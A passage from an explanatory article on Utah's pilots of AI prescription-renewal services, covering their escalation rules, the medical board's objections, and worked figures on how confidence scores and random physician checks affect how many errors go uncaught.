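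The escalation rules for Doctronic and Legion don't include a confidence score. Legion's system must hand over a case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. Doctronic's must do so if it finds conflicting information, possible complications or too much "clinical complexity", which software could in principle measure with a confidence score. A fixed rule has the advantage of applying however confident the model is, but it still depends on the model recognising the condition and can't catch a danger that nobody listed.

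The pilots have met strong opposition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the system had to show consistent safety before the next phase. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

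The state's answer covers only the first phase. After that, safety depends on the random checks. If physicians checked 50 prescriptions a month and the error rate rose to 1%, they would need about six months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. A confidence score could help physicians choose doubtful cases for extra checks, as long as the random checks continued.

### When does a score reduce harm?

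The case for using imperfect confidence scores is strongest when staff can't check every answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 200 answers with the lowest scores. If reviewers spot 80% of the errors in the answers they check, they would catch 24 errors by checking those 200, compared with about 8 by checking 200 at random.

| Answers reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
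|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 8 | 42 |
| The 200 with the lowest scores | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The confidence score's effect on safety depends on whether it adds to human review or replaces some of it. If a service can review only 200 of 1,000 answers, using the score cuts the remaining errors from 42 to 26. But the remaining errors rise from 10 to 26 if a service that used to review all 1,000 answers relies on the score to review only 200 and save money.

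Full review can also catch fewer errors than expected. If reading 1,000 answers tires the reviewers so much that they spot only 40% of the errors, they miss 30, and using the score to choose which answers to review would leave slightly fewer with a fifth of the work. An operator would have to measure the reviewers' accuracy under both arrangements, because a comparison of uncertainty methods doesn't measure it.

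Confidence scores are most likely to give false assurance when a model's main errors are ones it repeats with high confidence. These errors end up among the accepted answers that nobody reads, and a reader who knows that the system flags doubtful answers may trust the others more than before. The most direct protection is to have people who haven't seen the scores mark a random sample of the accepted answers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the sample must contain about 300 answers and no errors. That is practical for many services, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 answers. When a single error could kill someone and there are few cases, no feasible sample can justify leaving high-scoring cases unchecked.
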